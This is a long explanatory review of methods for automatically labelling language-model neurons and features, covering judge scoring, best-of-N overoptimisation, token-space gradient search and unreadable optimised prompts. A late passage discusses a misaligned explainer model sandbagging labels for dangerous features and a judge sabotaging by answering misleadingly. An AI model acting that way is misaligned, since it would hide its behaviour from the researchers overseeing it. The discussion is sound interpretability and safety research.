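The result shows that the judge predicts these neurons better from the automatic labels than from labels an expert wrote quickly, but not that a person would, because nobody asked people to make predictions. The comparison also favoured the explainer, which had 25 attempts to the expert's three, and the fine-tuned judge had been trained on labels in the explainer's style. The automatic labels still scored higher with the second judge, which had no such training, so style can't explain the whole difference. The judge's score also influenced the human labels, since the researchers chose the expert by that score and the expert revised labels to raise it.

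Choi and colleagues warn that, during fine-tuning, the judge could learn to link labels to activations in ways that make no sense to people, and could then give higher scores to labels that people find harder to interpret. They suggest collecting the activations that people would predict from a label and training the judge on those.

Testing on new excerpts only partly guards against this. Choi and colleagues found that scores fell by an average of 0.04 on new excerpts, so the winning labels had benefited slightly from excerpts that happened to favour them. But the same judge scored both sets, so if it misread a label, the mistake would affect both scores.

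### What the best of twenty is worth

Simple arithmetic shows how much a selected label owes to its quality and how much to the judge's errors. Let $q$ be a label's true quality, for instance how well a careful person could predict the neuron from it, and let the judge's score be $s = q + e$, where $e$ is the judge's error. Suppose that the candidates for one neuron differ in true quality with a standard deviation of 0.1, and that the errors are independent of quality and have the same standard deviation. If both follow a normal distribution, the scores have a standard deviation of

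$$\sqrt{0.1^2 + 0.1^2} \approx 0.141$$

The highest of 20 draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean. The winning label therefore looks 1.87 × 0.141 ≈ 0.26 better than an average candidate. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the formula for how much of this is real:

$$\mathbb{E}[q \mid s] = \mathbb{E}[q] + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(q)}{\mathrm{Var}(q) + \mathrm{Var}(e)}\,\big(s - \mathbb{E}[s]\big)$$

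With equal variances the fraction is one half, so the winner's true advantage over the average is about 0.13. The rest of its apparent advantage is chance error in its favour.

| Candidates | Winner looks better by | Winner is better by |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| 20 | 0.26 | 0.13 |
| 50 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| 1,000 | 0.46 | 0.23 |

Selection is still well worth doing. Selecting from 20 candidates with a perfect judge would gain 0.19, and selecting with this very noisy one gains about 70% of that. More candidates always help, because a higher score means higher expected quality, but each additional candidate helps less. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) gives the standard result that the highest of $N$ draws is on average at most $\sqrt{2 \log N}$ standard deviations above the mean, a bound that grows very slowly with $N$.

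The same arithmetic applies to Transluce's comparison with the expert. The best of 25 draws is on average 1.97 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 3 is 0.85 above. If the expert and the explainer wrote equally good labels, and the lasting differences between attempts at one neuron had a standard deviation of only 0.054, the extra attempts alone would produce a gap of 0.06. The calculation is rough because the expert was revising, not drawing at random. But the five attempts at the "ab" neuron ranged from 0.01 to 0.86, so differences of that size are plausible.

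### When more candidates make things worse

This assumes that the judge's errors are unrelated to what a label says. An error that raised every candidate's score equally would do no harm either, because the ranking would stay the same. Errors that favour a particular sort of label are a problem, such as simulation's bias towards overly broad labels, which EleutherAI describes. A larger pool of candidates is more likely to contain such a label.

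A small example in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) can be adapted to labels. Suppose an explainer produces an accurate label, a mediocre label and a flashy label, with true qualities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4 and superficial appeal to the judge of 0.2, 0.3 and 1.0. If the score is 60% quality and 40% appeal, the accurate label gets 0.62, the mediocre one 0.48 and the flashy one 0.64, so the flashy label scores highest whenever it is among the candidates, even though its true quality is the lowest.

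How often the flashy label wins depends on the size of the pool. Suppose the explainer writes it once in a hundred attempts and writes the accurate and mediocre labels equally often. The winner's average true quality is then 0.75 with one candidate, 0.87 with five and 0.81 with 20. With 200 it is 0.47, far worse than with no selection. The judge's average score for the winner rises throughout. Someone who checked this judge on a few random labels would think it fairly good, because it ranks the accurate label above the mediocre one and the flashy label seldom turns up.

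*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) derives a similar reversal for right and wrong answers whose scores are normally distributed. Selection first helps and then harms if right answers score higher on average ($\mu_c > \mu_w$) but the scores of wrong answers are more spread out ($\sigma_w > \sigma_c$). The highest wrong score catches up with the highest right score at roughly

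$$n^\star = \exp\!\left(\frac{(\mu_c - \mu_w)^2}{2(\sigma_w - \sigma_c)^2}\right)$$

If good labels scored 0.60 on average with a standard deviation of 0.05, and misleading ones scored 0.30 with a standard deviation of 0.15, the best misleading label would start to outscore the best good one at around 90 candidates.

Heavy-tailed errors, which are occasionally enormous, are worse still. When errors are heavy-tailed and quality is not, an extremely high score is nearly always due to one huge error, so the winner of a very large pool is of about average quality. *Whether or Where?* (2026) credits this analysis to Kwa and colleagues in 2024. But a simulation score is a correlation, which can't exceed 1, and this limits how large its errors can be. So for labels, the flashy candidate is probably the better model of what could go wrong.

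Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured the effect in 2022 on reward models, which developers train to predict which of two answers a person would prefer. Human ratings were too expensive, so the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, called the gold model, to label 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then picked the best of $n$ answers by a small model's score and scored the picked answers with the gold model.

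The gold score rose at first and then fell. It closely followed

$$R = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\log n - \tfrac{n-1}{n}}$$

where $d$ measures how far selection has moved the answers from the unselected ones, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the small reward model. The curve peaks at $d = \alpha / 2\beta$. The researchers chose this formula from data up to $n$ = 1,000, and it went on to predict the results up to 60,000. Larger reward models and more training data gave higher gold scores and a gentler decline. Training against the small model by reinforcement learning also made the gold score rise and fall.

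Gao, Schulman and Hilton point out that independent normal errors can't produce a decline like this, because the gold score would then keep rising. They mainly attribute the decline to answers unlike any the small model was trained on. For example, if longer answers were always better in its training data, it would keep giving longer answers higher scores well after the extra length had stopped helping.

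*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) later examined how much the training data matters, using a gold model with 70 billion parameters, up to 300,000 comparisons and up to 8,192 candidates. The highest achievable gold score grew in line with $\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons. If the score were exactly proportional to that, 500 times as much data would raise it by only about 40%.

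Other researchers have tried to make selection less sensitive to single high scores. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), which studies models that control robots, tests a rule that favours high-scoring candidates but doesn't always pick the top one, and finds that it helps modestly. *From Curiosity to Caution* recommends pessimism, which means lowering the scores of uncertain candidates. *Whether or Where?* proposes checking a sample of candidates for whether true quality still rises among the very highest scores.

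These results are only an analogy for labels. Transluce's pools of 25 and 50 were small by the standards of these experiments, and even counting the explainer's training, the selection was weaker than taking the best of 150 labels from the original explainer. So there is no particular reason to think its labels are past the peak, but without human measurements nobody can say where the peak is. The advice to collect more data also needs care, because a reward model learns from the preferences it stands in for, while Transluce's judge learned from neuron activations. More activation data would make the judge better at predicting neurons from labels, but would not bring its interpretation of labels closer to a person's.

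Selecting among candidate labels can't fix some faults. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found a neuron in the same Llama model that makes the next word more likely to be "John", both in text about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and in text about who wrote the fourth Gospel. Transluce's label describes the activating text and doesn't mention John, and a candidate that did would probably not have scored higher in simulation.

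Automatic labels are still useful in practice. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap use a Claude agent or a similarity search to choose neurons based on their labels, the passages that activate them most strongly and their effects on the output. The chosen neurons generally detect harmful text better than a keyword search, though usually less well than a trained classifier. This is little evidence of how well people understand the labels, because the labels were only part of the information used and people did not choose the neurons.

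### Labels from experiments

The interpretability company Goodfire returned to neurons in October 2026 with Cammarata's essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, which argues that the neurons of modern models are far easier to understand than most researchers believe. Cammarata had started OpenAI's 2023 labelling project, which found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. The essay gives a preliminary estimate that roughly 90% of neuron "poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron) in the newer model Qwen3-32B have one main job.

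Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, objected that the essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* (2026). The disagreement matters for labels. One of Cammarata's examples is a neuron that detected "iy" and expanded during training to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself". One can reasonably call that a single function with offshoots, but a reader given the label "iy" would not expect the neuron to fire on "do it yourself".

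In November, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) gave the technical evidence in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, using the model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. They first showed that weak activations matter little, since switching off the weakest 92.2% on each pass through the model raised its prediction error by only 2.9%. They then traced which earlier neurons make a given neuron fire and which later ones use its output, and grouped these patterns into a small number of roles per neuron.

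Language model agents wrote the labels. They plan and run experiments, so they can gather new evidence about a neuron instead of guessing from a fixed set of excerpts. In principle, this makes misleading labels less likely, because the neuron's response to an experiment doesn't depend on how a judge model interprets English.

Tigges and colleagues report three results for a judge that has the label. One is that it can tell passages on which the neuron fires from random text with 95% accuracy. But random text rarely contains similar passages on which the neuron doesn't fire, so a label as broad as "the word stop" could do just as well.

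The second result comes from simulation. Removing a neuron makes the model's predictions worse, and replacing its activations with the judge's predicted ones undoes some of the damage. The judge's activations undid 73% of the damage that the best possible replacement could undo. This measure is more informative than a correlation because it depends on what the neuron does for the model. It resembles the ablation score that OpenAI found too compute-intensive for routine use.

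The 73% applies only to strong activations. Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, a paper largely by Goodfire researchers, describe their colleagues' labels with the same restriction. They also give a reason to be careful when interpreting the damage from removing a single neuron. In Llama-3.1-8B they found six neurons that together make the model choose a word starting with a vowel after "an". Removing any one of them did almost no damage, because the other five still produced the effect. For neurons like these, even a large share of the restorable damage may be a very small amount.

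### Writing new text from the label

In the third test, a model uses the label to write text, and the researchers measure how strongly the neuron fires on that text. The texts made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

It is harder for a label to pass this test merely by suiting the judge. In detection, the judge chooses between existing passages, and active passages differ from random ones in many ways, such as subject or format. A label that only hints at one of these differences can be enough. Here, the writer has no passages to choose between and must produce text that activates the neuron. A label that the judge overrates has no advantage, because the test measures the neuron's activation rather than the judge's opinion. If the label leaves out something required to activate the neuron, and the writer doesn't supply it by chance, the neuron won't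 activate.

A label needs only one strong trigger to pass Goodfire's test, so it can cover one of a neuron's roles and miss the rest. A broad label can also pass if the writer has several attempts. Suppose a neuron fires only on "don't stop", and one in ten sentences written from the label "the word stop" contains that phrase. Ten attempts would then include at least one success 65% of the time. Huang and colleagues' measure of precision would give this label a low score, because only a tenth of the sentences make the neuron fire. Reporting that share as well as the strongest activation would make Goodfire's test much stricter.

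The test also does not rule out a private code or a shared misunderstanding between the explainer and the writer. If both misread "leporid" as "leopard", the label "leporid" would pass for a leopard neuron, because the neuron would fire strongly on the writer's text.

Tigges and colleagues' summary of their results mentions no ratings by people, and in all three tests a model reads the label. The writing test could easily be adapted to have people write the text from the label. A strong response from the neuron would then show directly that they had understood at least part of what it responds to.

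## Searching for the label by gradient descent

OpenAI, Transluce and Goodfire used language models to generate labels. Schulz and Fallows (2025), in *Automated Feature Labeling with Token-Space Gradient Descent*, kept the judge but removed the explainer. Their method adjusts the label in small steps that bring the judge's predictions closer to the feature. They argue that a language model can check whether a word fits a description much more easily than it can produce the description.

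Searching by gradient descent optimises against the judge more directly than Transluce's choice among 25 candidates did. A language model wrote all of those candidates, so even the bad ones were ordinary phrases. A search through the whole vocabulary isn't limited to ordinary phrases, and it could end on any token that happens to make the judge answer correctly.

### A label that mixes tokens

Gradient descent works in small steps, and there is no small step from "rabbit" to "animal". Schulz and Fallows get around this by letting the label be a mixture. They keep a list $\mathbf{v}$ with one number for every token in the vocabulary and turn it into probabilities $\mathbf{p}$. They then use the probabilities to average the vectors by which the model represents tokens, which are stored in a matrix $E$:

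$$\mathbf{p} = \mathrm{softmax}(\mathbf{v}), \qquad \mathbf{e} = E\,\mathbf{p}$$

If $\mathbf{p}$ gives "animal" 70% and "rabbit" 30%, then $\mathbf{e}$ lies between the vectors for the two words. No word has that vector, but the judge, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, can process it like any other.

The judge's prompt contains a sentence, one word from it and the label. The judge has to answer 1 if the word is an example of the concept and 0 if it isn't, and its prediction is the probability it gives to 1. Every step from $\mathbf{v}$ to this probability is differentiable, so gradient descent can change $\mathbf{v}$ to improve the predictions.

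The features were synthetic. For each one, Schulz and Fallows took a short text and set the feature to 1 on the tokens that fitted a concept and to 0 on the rest. They gave the active tokens extra weight, so that each batch was half active and half inactive. The search then minimised a sum of three terms:

$$L = L_{\text{acc}} + \lambda_{\text{ent}} L_{\text{ent}} + \lambda_{\text{kl}} L_{\text{kl}}$$

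$$L_{\text{acc}} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t}\big[f(t)\log m(t) + (1-f(t))\log(1-m(t))\big]$$

$$L_{\text{ent}} = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i, \qquad L_{\text{kl}} = \sum_i p_i \log\frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

Here $f(t)$ is the feature's value on token $t$, $m(t)$ is the judge's prediction, and $q_i$ is the language model's probability for token $i$ at the label's position in the prompt.

The accuracy term, $L_{\text{acc}}$, does not reward readability, since a blend of 40 tokens would bring it to zero if it led the judge to perfect predictions. The entropy term, $L_{\text{ent}}$, is zero when a single token has all the probability and grows as the probability spreads out, so it pushes the label towards something that can be printed. The divergence term, $L_{\text{kl}}$, penalises tokens the model would not expect in that position. Developers use a similar penalty in reinforcement learning to keep text readable.

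These last two terms only partly protect readability. Any single token satisfies the entropy term, even a meaningless one. The divergence term favours tokens that Llama predicts are likely, but Llama predicts one token at a time, so the opening fragment of a suitable word can score as well as a whole word.

The two terms also partly cancel. Writing $H(\mathbf{p})$ for the entropy, their weighted sum is

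$$\lambda_{\text{ent}}L_{\text{ent}} + \lambda_{\text{kl}}L_{\text{kl}} = (\lambda_{\text{ent}} - \lambda_{\text{kl}})\,H(\mathbf{p}) - \lambda_{\text{kl}}\sum_i p_i \log q_i$$

In four of the six runs Schulz and Fallows report, both weights were 0.2, so the entropy cancels out. The remainder is smallest when all the probability is on the token the model most expects. In those four runs, the search was in effect trading off correct predictions against how expected the label was.

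### The six runs

| Feature | Training text | Final label | Weight on divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | sentences | "animal" | 0.2 |
| Numbers | single words and digits | "number" | 0.2 |
| Mammals | single words, with many other animals | "mamm" | 0.1 |
| Chinese text | English and Chinese sentences | "中文" | 0.05 |
| Mammals | sentences, with few other animals | "animal" | 0.2 |
| Palindromes | sentences | "a" | 0.2 |

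The search found labels that anyone could use for the animal and number features. For the animal feature, it settled on "animal" after about 500 steps. Before that, "Anim" and "rabbit" had a good share of the probability for a while, which suggests that the search was moving through related meanings rather than finding the answer by chance. The number feature was active on both digits and words such as "five". Its search quickly reached "number", after giving some probability to "num" and the German-looking "nummer".

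Two other labels work for the judge, but a person has to interpret them. For the mammal feature, the search on single words ended at "mamm" after about 300 steps. Llama's vocabulary has a token for "mammals", but it never gained much probability. The form of the divergence term may help to explain this, because "mamm" is a natural way for a label to begin. A person who sees "mamm" beside a few examples will probably understand it, but without the examples it could just as well be the start of "mammoth" or "mammogram".

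For the Chinese text, the search seemed to be stuck in a blend of uninformative tokens until about step 280, when it jumped to "中文", which means "Chinese". The English word "Chinese" had briefly been prominent around step 40. The divergence term probably favoured the English word, since the whole prompt was in English, but this run gave that term its lowest weight, 0.05. At that weight, a token a thousand times less expected than another gets a penalty only 0.35 higher. At 0.2 the difference would be 1.38, and the search might have settled on "Chinese". Whether "中文" counts as a readable label depends on whether the reader knows Chinese.

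Schulz and Fallows blame the data for the failed mammal run. Animals other than mammals were rare in the sentences, so the label "animal" was seldom wrong. Their sample of six sentences has 35 words, of which four name mammals (cat, mouse, dog and bear) and three name other animals (bird, frog and duck). A judge that applied "animal" correctly would accept all four active words and reject 28 of the 31 inactive ones, for a balanced accuracy of (1.00 + 0.90)/2 = 0.95. As in the "stop" example, the inactive words include too few near misses.

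To test this explanation, they built a set with many more non-mammals, and the search produced "mamm". But that wasn't the only change. The new set consisted of single words instead of sentences, and the new run made ten times as many passes through the data and halved the weight on the divergence term. The lower weight could matter a good deal. If the judge gave a 95% probability that each bird, frog and duck fitted the label, those mistakes would add only about 0.15 to the accuracy term. At a weight of 0.2, a label ten times less expected than "animal" would add 0.46. The search could then settle on "animal" even if "mamm" gave perfect predictions. So the divergence term, which favours natural labels, may have helped to produce the wrong label.

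Schulz and Fallows suggest sampling equally from four groups of tokens: active tokens that the judge currently gets right, active tokens it gets wrong, inactive tokens it gets right, and inactive tokens it gets wrong. This would give the mistakes more weight, provided the text contains some near misses.

The palindrome run failed because of the judge. The feature was active on words such as "kayak", "civic" and "radar", and Llama could not pick these out even when it was given the correct label. Huang and colleagues had a similar problem when GPT-3.5 interpreted labels about spelling. If no label improves the predictions, the accuracy term cannot guide the search, and the other two terms, equally weighted in this run, favour whichever token is most probable under the model. The result was "a", which is too uninformative to be mistaken for a description. A judge that made small, systematic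 errors about palindromes could have led to a label that looked reasonable but was wrong.

### What the runs leave open

Schulz and Fallows ran no human study and tested only one-token labels, using artificial features instead of real SAE features. They built each feature around a concept with a short name, so they could easily tell whether the search had found it. Nobody knows the name of a real feature in advance, and many real features have no one-token name. For example, no single token can describe a feature that fires on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't".

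They tuned the weights and learning rate separately for each feature and don't know whether one setting would work for all. They suggest trying settings automatically until the label settles on one token and the accuracy term is low. This would rule out "a" as the label for palindromes, but it might not rule out "animal" for mammals, because "animal" predicts well on text that mentions few animals other than mammals.

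The method also takes a lot of compute, because every feature needs its own optimisation, whereas an explainer can write a label in one reply. Schulz and Fallows point out that a reasoning model might need to write at length to work out a complex feature, which could take as much compute or more. They later stopped developing the method, which had not worked as well as they had hoped.

### Keeping the language model out of the writing

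Schulz and Fallows still see a possible use in AI safety. If researchers are looking for the features behind a model's dangerous behaviour, and the explainer is itself a misaligned language model, it might deliberately write poor labels for those features, which they call sandbagging. They suggest that gradient descent could be more robust because it has no motive to do this.

The argument is reasonable but limited, because the judge is still a language model. If the judge answered wrongly whenever the label approached the right concept, the search would move away from that concept. The palindrome run shows how an unhelpful judge can affect a label, though in that case the cause was lack of ability. The model also supplies the probabilities $q$, which help determine which tokens count as natural.

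Sabotage would probably be harder for a judge than for an explainer. The judge sees one word in one sentence, with a blurred label, and has to answer immediately with a 0 or a 1. To hide a feature, it would have to recognise what was happening from this limited information and give misleading answers consistently across many examples. Researchers could also choose a small model they trust more, since judging takes less skill than writing labels. But a judge that is too weak will fail on subtle features, as Llama did on palindromes, and dangerous behaviour may well depend on those.

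Removing the explainer also creates a risk unrelated to motives, because gradient descent will use any quirk of the judge that lowers the loss. This risk is small for a single-token label but would be much larger for a label of ten tokens.

### Optimised prompts that people cannot read

Research on prompts gives some idea of what longer labels might look like. A prompt is text that someone gives a language model to make it do a task. Researchers have often searched for the string of tokens with which a fixed model performs best, much as Schulz and Fallows searched for a label. But a prompt doesn't have to explain the task to anyone, and most of these searches didn't reward readability, so their results are closer to a worst case for longer labels than to a forecast.

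Shin, Razeghi and colleagues (2020), in *AutoPrompt*, added a few "trigger" tokens to each input and had a model fill in a blank at the end. They used the gradient to estimate which replacement for a trigger token would most increase the probability of the right answer. Leaving out a part that is the same for every candidate, the estimated gain from a token with vector $\mathbf{w}$ is

$$\mathbf{w}^{\top}\,\nabla \log p(y \mid x)$$

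where $y$ is the right answer, $x$ is the full prompt, and the gradient is taken at the vector of the token to be replaced. They tried out the most promising candidates, kept the best and repeated the process.

The model RoBERTa classified film reviews as positive or negative with 91.4% accuracy using the optimised prompt, compared with 85.2% using a handwritten one that ended "this movie was". The optimised prompt put "atmosphere alot dialogue Clone totally" between the review and the blank. In a test of factual knowledge, another model, BERT, got 43.3% of answers right with optimised prompts, compared with 34.1% for the best earlier method with one prompt per type of fact. Some of these prompts contained recognisable hints, such as "ediatric striker ice baseman defensive" for a sports player's position.

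Shin and colleagues acknowledge that the prompts are not interpretable. They also found that on unbalanced data the prompts often just made the most common answer more likely. As in the failed mammal run, the search raised its score in an easy way that the data did not penalise.

Reinforcement learning produced similar strings. In *RLPrompt*, Deng, Wang and colleagues (2022) trained a small network to write prompts and rewarded it for how well another model did the task with them. Their five-token prompts averaged 75.8% over seven classification tasks, against 68.6% for handwritten prompts. One prompt learned for a different task, rewriting reviews to change their sentiment, was "Parameters Comparison )=( Compare either".

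These strings were optimised for tasks. Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023), in *Prompts have evil twins*, looked instead for strings that act like a particular readable prompt. They measured how far a string $p$ is from the original prompt $p^*$ by comparing how probable each makes the responses $y$ that the original produces:

$$d = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim P(\cdot \mid p^*)}\big[\log P(y \mid p^*) - \log P(y \mid p)\big]$$

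A distance of 0 between two prompts means they have the same effect. For each of 100 prompts, the study generated 100 responses with the model Vicuna-7B and searched for another string that made those responses as probable as possible. For comparison, GPT-4 read the same responses and guessed the prompt.

For "Describe the star formation process", GPT-4 guessed "What leads to the creation of new stars?", at a distance of 16.3 from the original prompt. The search found "Produ bundculesтикcation of stars efect", at a distance of 4.4. The search ended closer to the original than GPT-4's guess in 92% of cases when it started from that guess, but in only 54% when it started from arbitrary tokens.

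A person would accept GPT-4's question as a fair paraphrase and would understand little of the garbled string, but the garbled string scores clearly better on the measure. If the score for labels behaved the same way, a thorough search would replace good descriptions with garbled strings.

People can partly understand such strings. Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues (2024), in *Evil twins are not that evil*, studied 208 ten-token strings that made the model Pythia-6.9B produce a given continuation. About a fifth of the tokens could be deleted without changing the output, and many others could be swapped for unrelated ones. The remaining tokens included keywords loosely related to the output, and a last token that usually led naturally into it. One string contained "autoimmune" and "antibodies", ended in "they", and led the model to write "attack the body's own tissues."

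The four researchers also marked which tokens looked important. The tokens they chose had a median of 2 substitutes that left the output unchanged, compared with 15 for the others, so their intuitions were quite good. But they could see the output while marking the tokens. As with labels, it is easier to make sense of a string after seeing the model's output than to predict the output from the string.

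### Readable text that has nothing to do with the task

A search can also end in text that reads well and means something else. Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Prompt Waywardness*, studied soft prompts, which are lists of vectors that training can adjust freely and that need not match any words. To read a soft prompt, one can replace each vector with the nearest token. Khashabi and colleagues tested how much this reading tells us, by training soft prompts to do a task while staying close to an unrelated text of their choice:

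$$\ell'(p_c) = \ell(p_c) + \gamma\,\mathrm{dist}(p_c, p_d)$$

Here $\ell$ is the error on the task, $p_c$ is the soft prompt, and $p_d$ is the chosen text. The experiments tested 62 texts on five classification tasks with GPT-2. About half of the texts were instructions for other tasks, and the rest were random sentences.

On four of the tasks, the nearest tokens reproduced the chosen text almost exactly, with an average word overlap of 94% or more, and accuracy fell by 2% or less. Results on the fifth task were only slightly worse. One prompt for classifying film reviews read as a line of code for keeping a number within limits. Khashabi and colleagues also tried texts that correctly described the task. Those prompts lost about 1.6% of their accuracy, roughly as much as the ones that read as irrelevant text, so the words a person would read were no guide to what the prompt did.

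Khashabi and colleagues extend this warning to searches over word probabilities, because a set of probabilities also amounts to a weighted average of token vectors. Schulz and Fallows search this way. Their label avoids the problem if one token ends up with all the probability, because the judge then receives that token's own vector. If the search stopped with 90% on "animal", the other 10% might contribute to the score, and the printed label would not show it. Scoring the winning token alone would be an easy way to check.

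Khashabi and colleagues found it hard to make a four-token prompt match the chosen text and still do the task, and the overlap stayed below 60%. Longer prompts and larger models made it easier. So the one-token limit, which looks like the main weakness of Schulz and Fallows' method, probably also kept its labels from being misleading. They propose removing the limit by optimising several tokens at once, which would make misleading labels more likely.

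### Whether other models can use the strings

These strings often work on models other than the one used in the search, so testing with a second model may not catch them. Deng and colleagues moved their prompts between models of different sizes and types and found that they kept much of their performance. Prompts from smaller models did about as well or better on larger ones, but prompts from larger models did much worse on smaller ones.

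Melamed and colleagues found the opposite pattern with size in a family of models that differ only in the number of parameters: strings from larger models worked well on smaller ones, but strings from smaller models did worse on larger ones. The two experiments used different tasks, models and search methods, so it's hard to say which of these explains the difference. Melamed and colleagues also gave 100 strings optimised on Vicuna-7B to a range of other models and had GPT-4 rate whether each response answered the original prompt. The share with the top rating was only 71% on Vicuna-7B, compared with 75% on Gemini Pro, 62% on GPT-4 and 36% on Claude 3 Haiku, so the strings lost little effectiveness on most of the other models.

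Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2025) reached the same conclusion with longer texts in *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs*. They shuffled the words in sentences and inserted special characters, then searched for versions from which two small models could reconstruct the original sentences. Five other models, including GPT-4o, answered questions about the resulting strings.

| Text given to the five other models | Questions about invented facts | Simple maths problems |
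|---|---|---|
| Original sentences | 0.98 | 0.88 |
| Shuffled words with special characters | 0.54 | 0.27 |
| Strings found by the search | 0.80 | 0.54 |

The shuffled text contains all the original words, so a model could answer some questions just by spotting keywords. Models that were not used in the search were more accurate on the searched strings, which shows that the search had added something they could use.

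This weakens the case for using different models as explainer and judge, or for rescoring labels with a second judge. Either precaution would catch a string that exploits a quirk of one model, but could miss a string that many models can use and people can't. A good score from a model that wasn't used to optimise the label therefore isn't evidence that a person could understand it.

### What readability costs

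Several of these projects tried to make the strings more readable, but this usually reduced performance. A common measure of readability is perplexity, which is low when a language model can predict the text well. Deng and colleagues restricted the choice of words in their prompts for rewriting reviews, which lowered perplexity from about 254,000 to 82. But the score for how well the rewritten reviews kept their content also fell, from 72.1 to 52.4. One of the fluent prompts for making reviews positive was "I love my life (". It is easier to read and hints at the mood, but a person couldn't tell from it what the task is.

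Melamed and colleagues added a penalty for unnatural text. The penalised strings were further from the original prompt than the unpenalised ones in 70% of cases, but still closer than GPT-4's guesses in 81%. Limiting the search to common English tokens removed many of the strange characters and made no significant difference to the match. This limit helps little, though, because a string of English fragments can still be nonsense.

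A search can optimise for low perplexity without producing a prompt people can understand. In *Towards Interpretable Soft Prompts*, Patel, Wang and colleagues (2025) added a reward for low perplexity to Deng and colleagues' method. With five-token prompts for classifying film reviews, accuracy fell from 0.81 to 0.71, and the sample prompt changed from "Role Owner Media Widget profoundly" to "Buffer Response Pattern Cache absolutely". Neither prompt shows that the task is about films. With 15 tokens, the search exploited the predictability of repeated words, and the sample prompt contained only "Site", "Manager" and "State", each repeated several times.

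The divergence term in Schulz and Fallows' loss is the same kind of measure. It worked fairly well for single tokens, where nothing can repeat and the vocabulary has many ordinary words. In a longer label, it could reward predictable filler.

*iPrompt* (Singh, Morris and colleagues, 2022) made readability a condition of the search instead of a penalty. A language model, GPT-J, was given examples of a task and proposed prompts in ordinary English. The method kept the prompts that worked best when GPT-J did the task, cut each one off at a random point, had GPT-J generate new endings, and repeated. Given pairs of numbers and their sums, for instance, it should arrive at something like "Add the inputs".

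Four doctoral students in machine learning rated how interpretable and accurate the results were, compared with a correct description. On a scale adjusted to run up to 100, the three groups of tasks had these average ratings:

| Tasks | *iPrompt* | *AutoPrompt* |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 60 | 25 |
| Language tasks, first collection | 56 | 21 |
| Language tasks, second collection | 42 | 21 |

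Readability didn't lower accuracy in this comparison. On the mathematics tasks, GPT-J was right 51.5% of the time with the readable prompts and 41.6% with *AutoPrompt*'s. When Singh and colleagues gave the same prompts to the much larger GPT-3, the figures were 62.1% and 40.8%, so only the readable prompts did better with the larger model. But *AutoPrompt* is a fairly weak baseline. In Deng and colleagues' tests it averaged only 56.7%, far below their own unreadable prompts. A stronger search might well have found unreadable prompts that beat the readable ones on GPT-J.

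Fluent prompts could also score well without describing the task. On GPT-3, "To summarize this review!" beat every comparable handwritten prompt at judging sentiment in a dataset of film reviews, although a person who followed it would write a summary. A fluent label that didn't describe its feature would be more worrying than gibberish, because a reader would have no reason to distrust it.

The method recovered the right description for tasks that GPT-J could perform, but usually failed on tasks that GPT-J couldn't do even with the correct prompt. Schulz and Fallows's method failed for a similar reason when Llama had trouble with palindromes. When GPT-J was given no examples while proposing descriptions, the measure of how highly the first correct description ranked fell from 0.278 to 0.015 on the first collection of language tasks.

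The readable results came from giving a language model the evidence and having it write the candidates. Transluce's selection among written labels works in much the same way. Schulz and Fallows wanted to remove this step in case the model sabotaged the labels, but the step also kept the text in ordinary language.

Optimised vectors remain hard to put into words. According to *Learning to Translate from Soft to Hard LLM Prompts* (2026), no dedicated model can yet translate a soft prompt into natural language reliably and fluently. For SAE features, *SAEExplainer* (2026) instead trains a language model to write the labels, using feedback from the features' real activations, so it learns to avoid labels that sound plausible but fail to trigger the feature.

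## An agent that could consult its scorer while writing labels

A language model that writes labels can also run experiments on the feature, check the score of each draft and try again. Parkhamchuk and Payne built an agent that works this way in the autumn 2025 round of SPAR, a mentored research programme in AI alignment, and had posted their results by June 2026. A language model wrote every draft, so the labels were in ordinary English, unlike those from the searches over tokens. The score still shaped the labels, because including facts that the judge could not use would not raise it.

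### Nineteen faulty labels out of fifty

Parkhamchuk and Payne first looked for faults that an agent might fix. They used Delphi, EleutherAI's software library for the pipeline that Paulo and colleagues developed, to label the first 50 features of an SAE for Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google. They then checked each label by hand against five criteria. In their view, a good label accounts for most of the feature's activations, takes one or two brief sentences, holds for edge cases and weak activations, has clear boundaries, and mentions any clear effect on the model's output. Nineteen of the 50 labels failed at least one criterion.

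| Fault | Labels | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Too broad or too narrow | 7 | Long lists of tokens that missed a pattern involving paragraph breaks |
| Misses that the feature is output-centric | 7 | A description of the input, for a feature that leads the model to write about applications |
| Wrong | 2 | "Short substrings", for a feature that fires on tokens ending in "u" |
| Unclear or too long | 3 | 89 words about days and times |

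The 89-word label for feature 44 lists particular markers for days of the week and the tokens that make up time ranges. Parkhamchuk and Payne say that 14 words would do, and the pattern they quote has only six: "temporal information in formal event announcements". Neuronpedia, a public website that catalogues features, has a similarly short automatic label for the feature, "information about public events and their details". A person can remember either short label while reading a new passage, but not an 89-word list. The judge can use the whole list every time, and exact tokens may even help it on fuzzing, where it has to decide whether particular marked tokens fit the label.

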